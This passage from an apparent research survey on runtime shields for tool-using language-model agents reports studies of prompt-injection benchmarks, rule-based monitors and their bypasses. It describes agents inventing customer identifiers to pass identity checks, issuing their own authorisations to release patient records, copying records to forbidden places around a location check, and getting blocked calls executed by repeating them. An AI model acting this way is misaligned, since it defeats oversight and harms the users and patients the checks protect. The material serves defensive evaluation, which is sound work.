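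### Replaying recorded attacks

An agent can also propose a harmful action because someone has tricked it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. AgentDojo, a benchmark for these attacks, includes recordings of thousands of runs. Another benchmark, STAC, contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful final step.

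*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used these recordings to test a monitor without running any agent. The monitor applied five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting things, turning off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (1,354 of 1,931) and 71.8% of the STAC chains (347 of 483), but also 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). In the banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, so a shield with these rules would be nearly useless to a bank.

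The study attributes this imprecision to the recordings, not to the logic. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule requiring approval for payments flags every payment as a violation. The monitor therefore did little more than recognise risky types of action, which a keyword list could also have done. The recordings also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "no more than three changes in six hours".

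More specific rules can separate attacks from ordinary work, for example by checking whether the recipient of a payment came from a source the user trusts. But an attacker who could plant one line in the record defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking the recipient to the specific lookup that produced it prevented this bypass without reducing detection.

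The results on timing are more encouraging. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first flag came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call. A shield could have intervened in time in all of these cases. However, the recordings don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Ray's result on gates, described earlier, shows that such recordings have this limit in general.

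### A shield in a running agent

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested how agents respond to refusals. Their main setting is a simulated assistant that organises medical evacuations. It has to obey rules about where aircraft and patient records may go, which permissions it needs before acting, and what documents may contain. Before a tool call takes effect, the shield tries it on a copy of the simulated world and checks the result against all the rules.

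The shield needs the whole history because the violations arise from combinations of steps. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with a simpler check that examined each call separately, using nine attacks they had designed and nine harmless runs. The simpler check missed six attacks and refused something in three of the harmless runs. The full shield, in its stricter setting, stopped all nine attacks and refused nothing in the harmless runs. Its developers acknowledge that using attacks they designed themselves makes the test favourable to the shield.

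Two agents then ran with and without the shield. One was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. In half the episodes, it read an instruction planted by an attacker. The other was a scripted planner that didn't know the rules and tried to evacuate the patient as fast as possible.

| Agent | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, planted instruction | 6 of 12 episodes | 0 of 12 |
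| Language model, no planted instruction | 1 of 12 episodes | 0 of 12 |
| Scripted planner | 77% of 400 episodes | 0% |

With only 12 episodes per condition, the results for the language model mainly show that the shield works on calls a model has written. The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls per episode with the planted instruction and 4.6 without it, so it interfered more with harmless work. The model could try again after each refusal, but every refusal takes time.

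The larger experiment with the scripted planner measures more precisely how much the shield interferes with the task. The planner delivered the patient's record in every episode without the shield and in 85% with it. The shield refused at least one call in 308 episodes, and the planner recovered in about 80% of those. In the 60 episodes it abandoned, no permitted facility was within reach, so failing was the correct outcome. The shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

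These figures probably overstate how well the shield works, because the script always responds sensibly to the reason for each refusal. It tries another facility if the location was wrong, or requests permission if it was missing. A language model has to work out such a response for itself.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier Tax* that language models often fail to do so. They tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under written rules. In the strictest set-up, a verifier checked each proposed action against the rules, and the agent could revise a rejected action. They ran 2,970 episodes across all set-ups.

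The verifier blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. After a blocked action, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in 21% of episodes in the simpler setting, but recovery was close to zero in the complex retail tasks. With checking and retrying, the models processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

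Many of the violations came from agents inventing customer identifiers. An agent that had to verify a customer's identity before changing an order would make up an identifier instead of asking for one. This resembles the substitution discussed earlier, because the agent satisfied the form of the check without verifying the customer's identity.

Dantas and colleagues treat this as the most important finding on enforcement in their survey. They conclude that a blocked agent tends to look for another unsafe route instead of failing gracefully, so blocking single actions doesn't ensure that the task is completed safely. They rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low" because it comes from one study of one kind of work and nobody has replicated the figures. They suggest this may happen because models have seen few refusals in training and make more mistakes after each one, but no study in their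 survey tests this explanation.

Another reason for caution is that the verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt, so it could share the agent's errors. And if the verifier rejected three attempts in one turn, the system executed the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues counted such actions as violations, but the verifier wasn't a hard constraint, because an agent could get a forbidden call executed by proposing it repeatedly. The 5% figure also doesn't measure how much enforcement reduced safe success, since some of these tasks would have failed or broken a rule without the verifier. That reduction is the agent's rate of safe success without the verifier minus its rate with it.

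Other systems have avoided this loss of task success. *LEANGUARD* returns the broken rule to the agent with a hint, and task success didn't change significantly with this feedback. Compared with a bare refusal, the feedback reduced repeated attempts and raised task success for four of the five models. On DTap, a separate test, the shield reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. The remaining attacks show that a proof about the checking program doesn't guarantee that a policy covers every harmful call.

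Dantas and colleagues describe an even better result for Agent-C, which steers the model towards an allowed call while it is writing, much as the token shield does. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Sah and colleagues used different models and methods, so the results aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that a shield's effect on task success depends heavily on whether it helps the agent find an allowed way to continue.

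### Routes that bypass the check

Kekatos and colleagues also tried to get around their own shield and found that it did not achieve complete mediation. Its rules about where patient records could go were sound, but the three tools for creating, copying and summarising records could place a record without triggering the location check. An agent could therefore copy a record to a forbidden place instead of sending it there. It could also open a connection to that place while no protected record existed, then create the record. They discovered this second gap when an agent in a live run happened on that order of steps by itself, without needing to understand the safeguard, as was also true of the Road Runner agent.

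A second failure occurred in a test when the agent authorised itself and then released a patient record. The shield required an authorisation before a record could leave, but the agent could use the tool that issued authorisations. The shield now records who issued each authorisation and ignores any that the agent issued. In some tests of this kind, the location rule, which is independent of the authorisation rule, still blocked the transfer after the agent had forged its permission.

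Kekatos and colleagues found these problems only after finishing the rest of their evaluation, and had to repeat all their measurements. They have since added an automatic test that tries to use every tool that can place a record to put one somewhere forbidden, and fails if the shield doesn't refuse. The test covers only tools they know can place a record, and they don't claim that their search for gaps was exhaustive.
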